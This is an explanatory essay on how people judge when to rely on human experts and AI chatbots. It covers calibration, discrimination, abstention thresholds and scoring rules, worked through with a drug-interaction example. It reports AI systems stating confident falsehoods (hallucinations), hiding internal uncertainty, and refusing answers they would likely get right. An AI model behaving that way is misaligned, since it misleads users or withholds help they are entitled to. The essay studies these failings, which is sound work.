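# Recognising One's Own Ignorance and When to Trust Human Experts and AI Systems

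## What it means to recognise one's own ignorance

Recognising one's own ignorance means telling the questions one can answer from those one cannot. Psychologists study this ability as part of metacognition, the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance, and philosophers have discussed it since Socrates. Anyone who consults a doctor or an engineer depends on that expert to notice when a question goes beyond their knowledge, because the person asking usually cannot. In the past few years, computer scientists have begun to study the same ability in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions on almost any subject and sometimes give wrong answers as fluently as correct ones.

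A man has used one medicine for years, and his doctor has just prescribed another. He asks a pharmacist whether he can take the two together, then asks a chatbot the same question. Each gives him a short answer. He can't check either one, because he has no training in pharmacology and could test the combination only by taking it. He can only look for signs of how far to rely on each source, meaning the human expert or AI system that gives the answer.

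### Knowing, knowing that one knows, and saying so

Three things about a source matter to him: how much it knows, how well it can tell what it knows from what it does not, and whether its words convey that difference to him. Here, how much it knows means how many pairs of medicines it would judge correctly. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) use "self-knowledge" for a model's recognition of what it does and does not know, and "self-expression" for its faithful statement of what it knows. They count a model as honest only if it has both.

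Each property can easily occur without the others. A pharmacist with thirty years' experience may get 97 of every 100 such questions right and feel equally sure of all 100. She has a great deal of knowledge but no self-knowledge about the three she gets wrong, so a customer who asks one of those hears the same confident yes. A trainee in his first week may know only twenty combinations, but he knows which twenty and looks up the rest. Another pharmacist may have doubts about this particular pair, but see six people in the queue and say "that's fine". She has self-knowledge, but the customer doesn't benefit from it. A chatbot can fail the opposite way, by ending every answer with advice to consult a professional. Because it adds this advice whether the answer is right or wrong, the advice doesn't help the user judge this answer.

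Language models, like the pharmacist who keeps her doubt to herself, can fail to convey their uncertainty. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes two ways to measure a model's confidence. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, in words or as a percentage, or they can read its internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In the studies the paper reviews, internal confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *Don't Ask* (2026) summarises the link between internal and stated confidence as weak to moderate, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes models that seem to hold signals of uncertainty but often fail to convey them. Some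 of the information the man needs may therefore be inside the system but never shown to him.

A source can also be more reliable on some topics than on others. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a test on drug questions in Thai, found that ChatGPT's answers were fully correct on general product information and adverse effects, while all three chatbots did poorly on children's medicines and on dietary and herbal supplements. There were only four questions in each category, and chatbots change quickly, so the ranking means little now, but the unevenness across topics is still informative. A review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reports a similar split from a comparison with clinical pharmacists. ChatGPT handled drug counselling well but was much weaker than the pharmacists at recognising complex adverse reactions.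 A customer who gets good answers about dosage has therefore learned little about how well the same source will answer a question about interactions.

### What "knows" means for a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers set the function's adjustable numbers by training it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further so that its output reads as a helpful reply. Unless they also connect it to a search tool or a database, the model does not look up the two medicines in a table. It produces fluent sentences whether or not it learned the relevant fact in training. A plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence is called a hallucination.

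The claim that such a system "knows" something describes its behaviour. A model knows that two medicines interact if it reliably gives the right answer, however the user words the question. It knows that it does not know an answer if it declines, hedges or shows low confidence on questions it would get wrong. None of this implies that the model experiences anything. Researchers use the same behavioural sense for animals. Steyvers and Peters cite work on rats that "report" their confidence in a choice by how long they will wait for a food reward. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) argue that metacognition can function without consciousness, though they also describe an ongoing dispute over whether models monitor themselves or only imitate people who do. The man with the two medicines does not need to settle that dispute, because a chatbot's expressions of doubt help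 him on either view if they fall mostly on its wrong answers.

### Four words for what confidence does

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often she is right. If a pharmacist tells 100 customers that she is 80% sure of her answer, and about 80 of those answers turn out right, she is well calibrated at that level of confidence. If she says 90% and is right only 70 times in 100, she is overconfident, meaning her confidence is higher than the share of her answers that turn out right. Underconfidence is the opposite error. Steyvers and Peters add that an apparent bias may be sensible, as when a person reports less confidence than her record supports because a confident mistake would do great damage.

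Discrimination is how well confidence separates a source's right answers from its wrong ones. Some papers call it metacognitive sensitivity or resolution. It can differ sharply from calibration. An assistant who answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and attaches "80% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help anyone find the 20 errors. Suppose a colleague says "99% sure" whenever she is right and "90% sure" whenever she is wrong. She is badly calibrated, since none of her 90% answers is correct, but a customer who had seen her record could sort her answers without a mistake.

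The colleague's fault is the easier one to live with. Given enough past answers, a listener can learn what her "90%" is worth and translate it. No translation helps with the assistant, whose confidence never varies. Without a record, on the other hand, the customer has to take numbers at face value, and then poor calibration can mislead him badly even where discrimination is good. (The formulas that measure each property belong to the testing of sources.)

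Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". Suppose a chatbot would get 82 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it answers only 60 and gets 57 of those right. Abstaining raises its accuracy on the questions it answers from 82% to 95%, but it also withholds 25 correct answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one. That comparison also determines the confidence threshold, which is the probability of being right above which acting on an answer is worth the risk.

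According to Liu and colleagues, a clinical AI system should say "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, key information about the patient is missing, or the question lies outside the system's scope. This answer is useful because it sends the case to a clinician.

### Trust and reliance

It helps to distinguish the man's attitude towards a source from what he does with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as an attitude towards a system in a situation of uncertainty, and reliance as observable behaviour, namely whether the person adopts the advice. The man may distrust the chatbot but still follow its advice because it is Sunday and the pharmacy is shut, or he may trust the pharmacist and still ring his doctor.

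Appropriate reliance means accepting a source's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. A customer who follows every word of a source that is right 95 times in 100 will do well, but is not relying on it appropriately, because they also accept the five errors. Raees and Papangelis describe such a user as merely complying with the system. Since the user may have no way to spot the errors, the definition is best read as a standard for a whole run of decisions, with no blame attached to any one of them. The source's signals matter so much because a person who cannot check the answers can approach this standard only if something else, such as the source's own confidence, marks out the doubtful ones.

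Trust is also hard to infer from behaviour. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and in 28.7% of those the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user did neither. Some of these users may have believed the answer and others may have checked it elsewhere, but the logs do not record which. A high rate of acceptance in a chat therefore cannot show that people trust a chatbot, let alone that they are right to.

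### Socrates and the craftsmen

The classic account of recognised ignorance is Plato's *Apology* (trans. Harold North Fowler, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914). Socrates tells the court at his trial that his friend Chaerephon once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess answered that no one was. This puzzled Socrates, who did not think he was wise at all. He set out to refute the oracle by finding a wiser man, and began with a politician known for his wisdom. The politician thought he knew things that he did not. Socrates concluded that he himself was wiser in one small respect: "what I do not know I do not think I know either". The popular version, "I know that I know nothing", is a later paraphrase and a stronger claim.

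Retellings of this story usually focus on the politicians, but the craftsmen are more instructive for anyone deciding whether to trust a prescription. Socrates expected the craftsmen to know many fine things, and they did. Plato has him say that in this they were wiser than he was. But because each of them practised his own craft well, he thought himself very wise in other, more important matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom* observes that Socrates might have counted them wise had they not claimed knowledge beyond their expertise.

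Socrates asked himself whether he would rather be like the craftsmen, with both their knowledge and their folly, and answered that he was better off as he was. He was judging what sort of person to be, which is a different question from whom to consult. A craftsman who knows about medicines but overrates himself on politics is still a better source on whether two medicines can be taken together than a philosopher who admits that he knows nothing about medicines. Admitting ignorance doesn't give the philosopher the knowledge that the question requires. The encyclopedia makes this point with an imaginary person whom nobody would ask for advice, because she knows very little, and nothing important, even though she is perfectly accurate about how little she knows.

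A newer entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), adds that many people who believe they are not wise are correct, and that someone whose role is to advise others plausibly needs a firm belief in her own competence. It also finds the link between wisdom and knowing one's ignorance in the Confucian *Analects* and the *Daodejing*, so the idea is not only Greek. Despite these objections, accuracy about one's limits still makes knowledge safer for other people to use, though it does not supply that knowledge.

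### Gaps in knowledge and chance in the world

Suppose the pharmacist does say "I'm not sure". She may not have looked up the combination, the man may not have told her about his kidneys, or nobody may have studied the two drugs together. In each case more knowledge would remove the uncertainty, although it would take a reference book in one case and a clinical trial in another. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. But she might also know from good studies that the combination causes bleeding in one patient in 200, and be unable to say whether this man will be the one. This uncertainty is usually called aleatory, and it lies in the world rather than in her knowledge, at least as far as anyone can now tell. The border between the two kinds can move, since a blood test may some day identify the patients who will bleed. Until then "one in 200" is a complete answer, and a pharmacist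 who gives it isn't missing anything a colleague could tell her.

Tests of language models have not always separated these matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether 20 models, now old, could identify unanswerable questions. The models had some ability to do so, but fell well short of humans. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the unanswerable questions included ones on which science has no consensus, ones that depend on too many variables and ones that are entirely a matter of opinion. Nobody can answer such questions, so a model might learn to recognise the type without recognising the particular gaps in its own knowledge. The man's question is different, since a competent pharmacist can probably answer it. Li and colleagues also describe a test fitted to a single model, which comes closer to what he needs.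 Researchers sample several answers to each question and count the question as unknown to that model if too few of the answers are right.

A source can report a gap in its knowledge only if it notices the gap. A pharmacist who has never heard of a new medicine notices at once, but one who memorised a warning list that has since changed does not, because an outdated fact feels just like a current one. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses an argument by the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that makes this problem seem almost impossible for human beings to solve. To double-check only when they have made a mistake, people would have to be sensitive to the mistake, and they were not sensitive to the mistakes they failed to detect.

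Agolli argues that artificial systems may escape this argument because their sensitivity to error need not all be in one place. Information about an error might be recoverable from a system's internal states, influence which conclusions the system keeps, or be available when the system assesses its own reasoning. Either of the first two can be true without the third. Agolli's argument is philosophical, and its premises about real systems still need testing, though there is some suggestive evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the mechanism that registers whether a person or thing is familiar to a model appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. If so, a medicine's name could register as familiar while the facts about its interactions were missing.

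A source that cannot see a specific gap in its knowledge can still honestly warn that it may be wrong. In Agolli's leading example, an evaluator warns that an investigation is probably defective because similar investigations usually have been, without locating any error in it. A pharmacist can do the same. If colleagues have corrected her on herbal products before, she can tell every customer who asks about one that she makes mistakes in this area, even though she cannot tell which of her answers are wrong. Her warning will also apply to many answers that were right.

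## How sure a source must be before you act on its answer

A chatbot tells the man that he can take his two medicines together. Whether he should act on this depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and on what he stands to gain or lose. Let acting on a right answer be worth 1 to him, let acting on a wrong one cost L, and let having no answer be worth 0. L is a ratio, so L = 3 means that a wrong answer does him three times as much harm as a right one does good. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth, on average,

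p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), his confidence threshold. The threshold is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3 and 90% when L = 9. If a wrong answer does no harm, L is 0 and so is the threshold, so any guess that could be right is worth acting on.

The same man may need two thresholds for one question, because a wrong "yes, take both" could put him in hospital, whereas a wrong "no" would leave him a few days without a medicine he could safely have had. If L is 9 for a wrong yes and 1.5 for a wrong no, he should want 90% before he acts on a yes but only 60% for a no. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of programs that can decline to answer, lists this kind of difference in harm as one reason to use several thresholds.

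Going without an answer may also do harm. If that harm is d, the threshold falls to (L − d)/(1 + L), so with L = 3 and d = 1 it drops from 75% to 50%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two medical cases with very different thresholds. Doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very probable, because it can kill and they have to act quickly. They want to be almost certain before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

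### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the rule for rejecting uncertain cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). He was writing about pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts inputs such as images into classes and can decline to classify those it is unsure of. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the modern form of the rule, which is to reject a case when the expected penalty for an error is greater than the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and r for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − r.

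The man's formula is the same rule on a different scale. Compared with a right answer, he loses 1 by going without and 1 + L by acting on a wrong one. He therefore loses 1/(1 + L) as much by rejecting an answer as by acting on a wrong one, and 1 − 1/(1 + L) is L/(1 + L). In the 1970s, Pauker and Kassirer proposed a medical version for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Setting B to 1 and H to L gives L/(1 + L) again.

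Under Chow's rule, a source only has to judge correctly whether an answer's probability of being right is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%, since the decision is the same. But the rule assumes that the probabilities are true ones, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that it is no longer appropriate when a program has estimated its confidence from data, as real programs do. An overconfident chatbot may say "90%" when the true probability is below a 75% threshold, so a user needs some way to test what a source's confidence means.

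### Two sources and a hundred questions

Suppose two sources are asked the same 100 questions. Source A answers all of them, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Source B answers 70, 66 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. If acting on a right answer gains one point and acting on a wrong answer loses L points, a user who acts on every answer scores 80 − 20L with A and 66 − 4L with B.

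| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Confidence threshold | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 66 |
| 0.875 | 47% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 62 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 54 |
| 9 | 90% | −100 | 30 |

A is the better source when L is below 0.875, and B is better when L is above it. B has 14 fewer right answers than A and 16 fewer wrong ones. If the two know equally much, B would have been right on 14 of the 30 questions it left unanswered, or 47%. Those answers are worth having only if the user's threshold is below 47%, and the threshold reaches 47% when L is 0.875.

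At L = 9, the threshold for acting on an answer is 90%. A's answers are right only 80% of the time, so a user who acts on all of them loses 100 points and would be better off without A. B's answers are right 94% of the time (66 out of 70), which is still above the threshold.

Real models can differ in the same way, and more sharply. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models, neither of them current, on 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. Although o4-mini got more questions right, it scores higher only when L is below about 0.08. At L = 1 the scores per 100 questions are −56.2 for o4-mini and −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is far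 less harmful at that level, but a user with L = 1 should not act on its answers to questions like these either, because only 43% of the answers it gave were right.

### When the user can check

So far the user has had to take an answer or do without. Often he can also check. Suppose that the man can ring his doctor, who always gives the right answer, and that the call costs him c in time and trouble. Checking is then worth 1 − c. Relying on the source is worth p(1 + L) − L, as before, so relying is better when

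p(1 + L) − L > 1 − c, or p > 1 − c/(1 + L).

With L = 3 and c = 0.4, the threshold is 90%, up from 75% without the telephone. An easy way to check raises the threshold because the user can replace a doubtful answer with a good one. If the burden of checking exceeds the value of the right answer (c greater than 1), he should not check, and the threshold returns to L/(1 + L).

At these values the threshold is 90%, and A's answers are right only 80% of the time. A gives the user no way to tell which answers are more reliable, so he has to check all 100 and scores 100 × 0.6 = 60. He would have scored the same by ringing the doctor about every question, so A was no use to him. B's answers clear the threshold, so he relies on those 70, for a score of 66 − 12 = 54, and checks the 30 questions B didn't answer, for another 18. His total is 72.

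If checking takes this much effort, A loses its advantage even when errors carry no penalty. At L = 0, the user scores 80 by relying on A, but 84 by relying on B and finding the answers it doesn't give. Once L is above 6, even 94% is too low, and he should check B's answers too.

Doctors have a similar three-way choice. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model from 1980 in which a doctor leaves a patient alone if the probability of disease is below one threshold, treats at once if it is above a second, higher one, and investigates further if it is in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how both thresholds depend on the accuracy of the test. The parallel is not exact, because a low probability of disease is a reason to do nothing, but the man still has to decide about his medicines when an answer is unlikely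 to be right.

Few checks are as good as the imaginary doctor's. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who either accepts an AI system's recommendation or works out the answer himself, with probability a of being right. The threshold becomes a − c/(1 + L). With c = 0.5 and L = 1, it is 75% for a user who never makes a mistake and 55% for one who is right 80% of the time. Someone who checks badly should therefore accept the source's answer more often, although he may not know how badly he checks. Bansal and colleagues also warn that their policy, in which the user accepts whatever the system is confident about, can be dangerous in practice. A system with a good record may fail without warning when conditions change. B's 94% comes from past questions and holds only for questions like them.

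### Why not pick the more accurate source?

A sceptic may think this is needlessly complicated, because accuracy is easy to understand and look up, and a source that is right more often should lead to better decisions.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the most accurate model need not be the most useful, though their evidence is less convincing than their argument. In a study without human participants, they retrained simple prediction models to be most useful to a simulated user who accepts confident recommendations and solves the remaining cases himself. One model, which predicted from hospital records which patients would die, lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the expected value of the team's decisions rose from 0.694 to 0.760. That measure uses the model's own confidence. When the researchers counted only whether each final decision was right or wrong, the value fell on all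 four of their real datasets, including a drop from 0.800 to 0.765 on the hospital records.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed 110 participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Each participant answered, saw an AI assistant's answer with a confidence rating, and could then change their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 rounds, so they could find out how well the ratings predicted whether the assistant was right. On their own, participants were right about 55% of the time. Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in discrimination, which the researchers measured as the chance that a right answer carried a higher rating than a wrong one. With 50% discrimination, which made the ratings useless, participants' final answers were right 67% of the time. This rose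 to 69% with 76% discrimination, 73% with 89%, and 78% with 99%. A fifth assistant was right only 55% of the time, no better than the participants, but had 99% discrimination. Its users also reached 78%, ahead of those who had more accurate assistants with lower discrimination.

This is good evidence that a less accurate source can be more useful. However, the task was artificial, with about 22 people for each assistant. The researchers also chose how informative to make the confidence ratings, and few real sources come near 99%.

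The result also depends on how much the user knows. In a boundary case of Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, the person is only guessing and should always follow the AI system. The system's confidence then makes no difference, and the more accurate system is always the better choice. Many people who consult an expert are in roughly this position. But the model assumes that they must give some answer and that a mistake is no worse than a missed point. The man with the medicines knows no pharmacology either, but he can ring his doctor or hold off taking the second medicine, so a source's doubts are still useful to him.

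Apart from this, the sceptic is right in some common situations. When errors do little harm and checking isn't worthwhile, as in a pub quiz, A scores higher than B. When a source is nearly perfect, it hardly matters whether it expresses doubt. A source that answers all 100 questions and gets 99 right scores 99 − L, which is more than B's 66 − 4L at any L. At L = 3 it also beats B with checking, by 96 to 72. But if each check takes 0.4 off the score, a user should check even this source's answers once L goes above 39.

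The sceptic is also right when a source's doubts are unrelated to its mistakes. Suppose a source knows as much as A but says "I don't know" to 30 questions picked at random. It will give 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so its answers are still right only 80% of the time. At L = 3 it scores 14, less than A's 20. A user who loses 0.4 points for each check still has to check everything, as he did with A.

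Judging sources by accuracy also makes practical sense, because accurate sources tend to have good discrimination. Li and Steyvers tested versions of several older language models on reading and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and discrimination. Someone who knows only the accuracy of two sources should therefore usually choose the more accurate one. But some of the models had low accuracy and high discrimination, so it's worth learning about both when possible.

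### The cost of saying "I don't know" too often

A source that answers only the 20 easiest of the 100 questions, and gets them all right, scores 20 whatever L is. At L = 3, that is no better than A, which makes 20 mistakes, and far worse than B, which scores 54. If the user can check each unanswered question himself, losing 0.4 points each time, his score rises to 68, against 72 with B, but he has to make 80 telephone calls instead of 30. Hendrickx and colleagues call it inadequate for practical use to answer almost everything with low accuracy, or to answer rarely with high accuracy.

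A needless refusal does more harm the further the answer's probability of being right is above the threshold. With L = 3 and no means of checking, withholding an answer that is 95% likely to be right loses the user 0.8 of the value of a right answer, while withholding one that is 76% likely to be right loses 0.04. A source therefore does little harm if it sets its threshold slightly too high, but a lot if it refuses questions it would almost certainly get right.

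Some users cannot put a number on L because, as Franc and colleagues note, the harm from an error and the harm from a refusal may come in different units, such as an injury and an hour's delay. A user can instead set the highest error rate he will tolerate among the answers a source gives, and choose the source that answers the most questions within that limit. Someone who tolerates 6% can use B, which is wrong on 5.7% of the questions it answers, and would prefer it to the source that answers only 20. Or he can set the number of questions he needs answered and choose the source with the lowest error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that when the true probabilities are known, all of these aims lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the risk is below some threshold and decline when it is above, with a random choice sometimes needed when it is exactly at the threshold. Even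 if B's average error rate is acceptable, a few of its 70 answers may be barely better than guesses, and a user who hears only "yes" or "I don't know" cannot tell which ones.

### Whose threshold it is

A pharmacology student revising for an exam could ask the chatbot the man's question word for word. A mistake would only lose her a mark, so she may accept an answer that is 50% likely to be right, while he wants 90%. The answer is equally likely to be right for both of them, and only L differs, because it depends on the person asking. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a chatbot does less harm by inventing a meaning for an acronym than by misstating how much weight a lift can carry. They also note that users seldom say how sure they need an answer to be.

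*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold for treatment varies with how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues include this in their formula as a number for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease, and the threshold rises in proportion to that number. If a patient who minds both equally should accept treatment at a 10% probability of disease, a patient in the same condition who minds the treatment's harms twice as much should accept it only at 20% or higher.

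The man may need help working out his own L. He may not know that two common medicines can cause internal bleeding. The pharmacist knows this and can tell him what would happen if the answer were wrong, but she won't know that he lives alone or is about to spend a week far from a hospital unless he tells her.

A source that declines to answer is applying a confidence threshold that may be wrong for the person asking. Suppose B had also answered its 30 doubtful questions and marked each answer "about 47% likely to be right". A user with L below 0.875 could then have acted on all 100 answers and scored as well as with A, and a user with a higher L could have ignored the marked ones and scored as well as with B. In theory, a marked guess is therefore never worse than a refusal, but only for users who take notice of the mark. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may often be better to withhold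 answers in which a model has very low confidence, particularly from people who disregard such warnings.

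## Testing whether a source's confidence means anything

The man with the two medicines can't test the chatbot himself because he can't mark its answers, but a hospital's pharmacists can. They write 100 questions about combinations of medicines, look up the right answers, and record the chatbot's reply to each question along with its stated confidence. After marking the replies, they test calibration by grouping them by stated confidence and comparing the confidence in each group with the share that were right. They then test discrimination by checking whether the right answers had higher stated confidence than the wrong ones.

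If the source uses phrases like "certain", "fairly sure" or "doubtful" instead of percentages, the pharmacists can group its answers by phrase and work out what share of each group was right.

Suppose they test three colleagues. Rosa, Sam and Tess each answer all 100 questions and get 80 right. Rosa says she is 80% sure of every answer. Sam says he is 96% sure of 50 of his answers, and 48 of those are right. He says he is 64% sure of the other 50, and 32 of those are right. Tess gives the same answers as Sam, but she says she is 99% sure of the 50 Sam is surer of and 90% sure of the rest.

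### Calibration curve and calibration error

A calibration curve plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that are right on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of answers. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. Rosa's single point and Sam's two points are all on the diagonal. Both of Tess's points are below it, because she is right 96% of the time when she says 99%, and 64% of the time when she says 90%.

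The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ w |p − q|.

The sum is over the groups, where w is a group's share of all the answers, p is its stated confidence, and q is the share of its answers that are right. Rosa and Sam both have an ECE of 0. Tess's ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.145, so her confidence is off by 14.5 percentage points on average.

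Most sources state many different confidence levels, so the tester has to sort them into ranges. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 15 ranges. The choice of ranges matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a range. If a source states 85% confidence in ten answers that are all right, and 95% in ten more of which eight are right, a range from 80% to 100% has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 90%, so the ECE is 0.

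A more serious weakness is that the ECE doesn't distinguish Rosa from Sam. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the less useful forecaster gets the better score. A hundred cardinals meet to elect one of themselves pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred is elected. A second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration is worse, because one of her five front-runners wins (20%) and none of the others do, but her forecast is more useful because it gives the winner a 10% chance rather than 1%.

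### The Brier score

The Brier score takes account of both properties. Score each answer y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong, subtract y from the stated confidence p, square the difference, and average over all N answers:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)².

A lower score is better. A right answer at 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.64, so Rosa scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Sam scores 0.1344 and Tess about 0.169. The papal forecaster who picks out front-runners scores 0.0085, which is sensibly better than the 0.0099 for the one who gives every cardinal 1%.

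A source cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hiding its doubts. If an answer has probability q of being right and the source states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The ECE lacks it, because Sam could drop his distinction, say 80% to everything and keep his perfect 0.

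The same algebra separates calibration from discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives his result by averaging the expression above over the groups. If a is the share right overall,

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum, which Murphy called reliability, is a squared version of the calibration error, so a low value is good. The sum subtracted from it is the resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in how often they are right. The remaining term, called uncertainty, depends only on accuracy and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three colleagues. Rosa has no calibration error and no resolution, so she scores 0.16. Sam's resolution is 0.0256, so he scores 0.1344. Tess has the same resolution, but her reliability term is larger, at 0.0343, so she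 scores above 0.16.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error. Tess's forecasts fail this test, so taking her numbers at face value gives worse probabilities than ignoring them and assuming 80% every time.

### Do the right answers carry more confidence?

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It has a simple meaning that doesn't require the curve. Pick one of the source's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random. The AUROC is the probability that the right one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

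AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

Sam has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 48 × 18 = 864 of them, the right answer is at 96% and the wrong one at 64%. Another 48 × 2 + 32 × 18 = 672 pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half, his AUROC is (864 + 336)/1,600 = 0.75. Tess's is the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. All of Rosa's pairs are tied, so hers is 0.5, which means her confidence carries no information. A value below 0.5 means that the source tends to be surer when it is wrong.

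Machine-learning papers often also use the name AUROC for how well a program separates two kinds of case, such as patients with and without a disease. Li and Steyvers warn that this is a different measure. A program can be good at telling sick patients from healthy ones but poor at telling which of its own diagnoses are wrong. Psychologists avoid the confusion by calling the measure for right and wrong answers the type 2 AUROC.

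A curve of error rate against the share of questions answered, which computer scientists call a risk–coverage curve, may be easier to use. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident, keeps the top tenth, the top fifth and so on, and records the error rate among the answers kept. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes the baseline, in which a random ranking gives the same error rate at every point. Rosa's curve is therefore flat at 20%. For Sam and Tess, the error rate is 4% up to half the questions, then climbs to about 15% at three quarters and 20% at all of them. Someone who can tolerate 6% errors could use about half of Sam's answers and none of Rosa's.

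Researchers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula AURC = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the error rate among the i most confident answers. A smaller area is better. Rosa's is 0.20, and Sam's and Tess's are both about 0.09. The area depends on both accuracy and discrimination, so a very accurate source can have a small area even if its confidence doesn't help the user distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

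### Tess's numbers can be repaired

The bottom two rows of the table use the scoring from the previous section with L = 3, which puts the user's threshold at 75%.

| | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% | 96% and 64% | 99% and 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1344 | 0.169 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Errors in the more confident half | 20% | 4% | 4% |
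| User's score, taking the numbers at face value | 20 | 42 | 20 |
| User's score after relabelling | 20 | 42 | 42 |

Tess has the worst Brier score of the three. A user who believes her "90%" acts on all 100 answers and does no better than with Rosa. But once the hospital has Tess's record, it can tell users to read her "99%" as 96% and her "90%" as 64%, which makes her exactly as useful as Sam. Relabelling doesn't help with Rosa, because she gives the same number for every answer.

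This is why a tester should check the AUROC or the resolution before rejecting a source for a poor Brier score. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves that resolution equals the variance of the relabelled numbers, so it measures how much information would remain after relabelling. Without relabelling, good discrimination may not protect the user, because someone who weighs a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right (*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, 2026).

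People can learn to do the relabelling in their heads if they find out quickly whether each answer was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 participants to judge whether an AI system's answers were correct. The system was right half the time, and the visual task was impossible, so participants had only the system's stated confidence to judge by. They learned whether the answer was correct after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident system, their judgements were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%.

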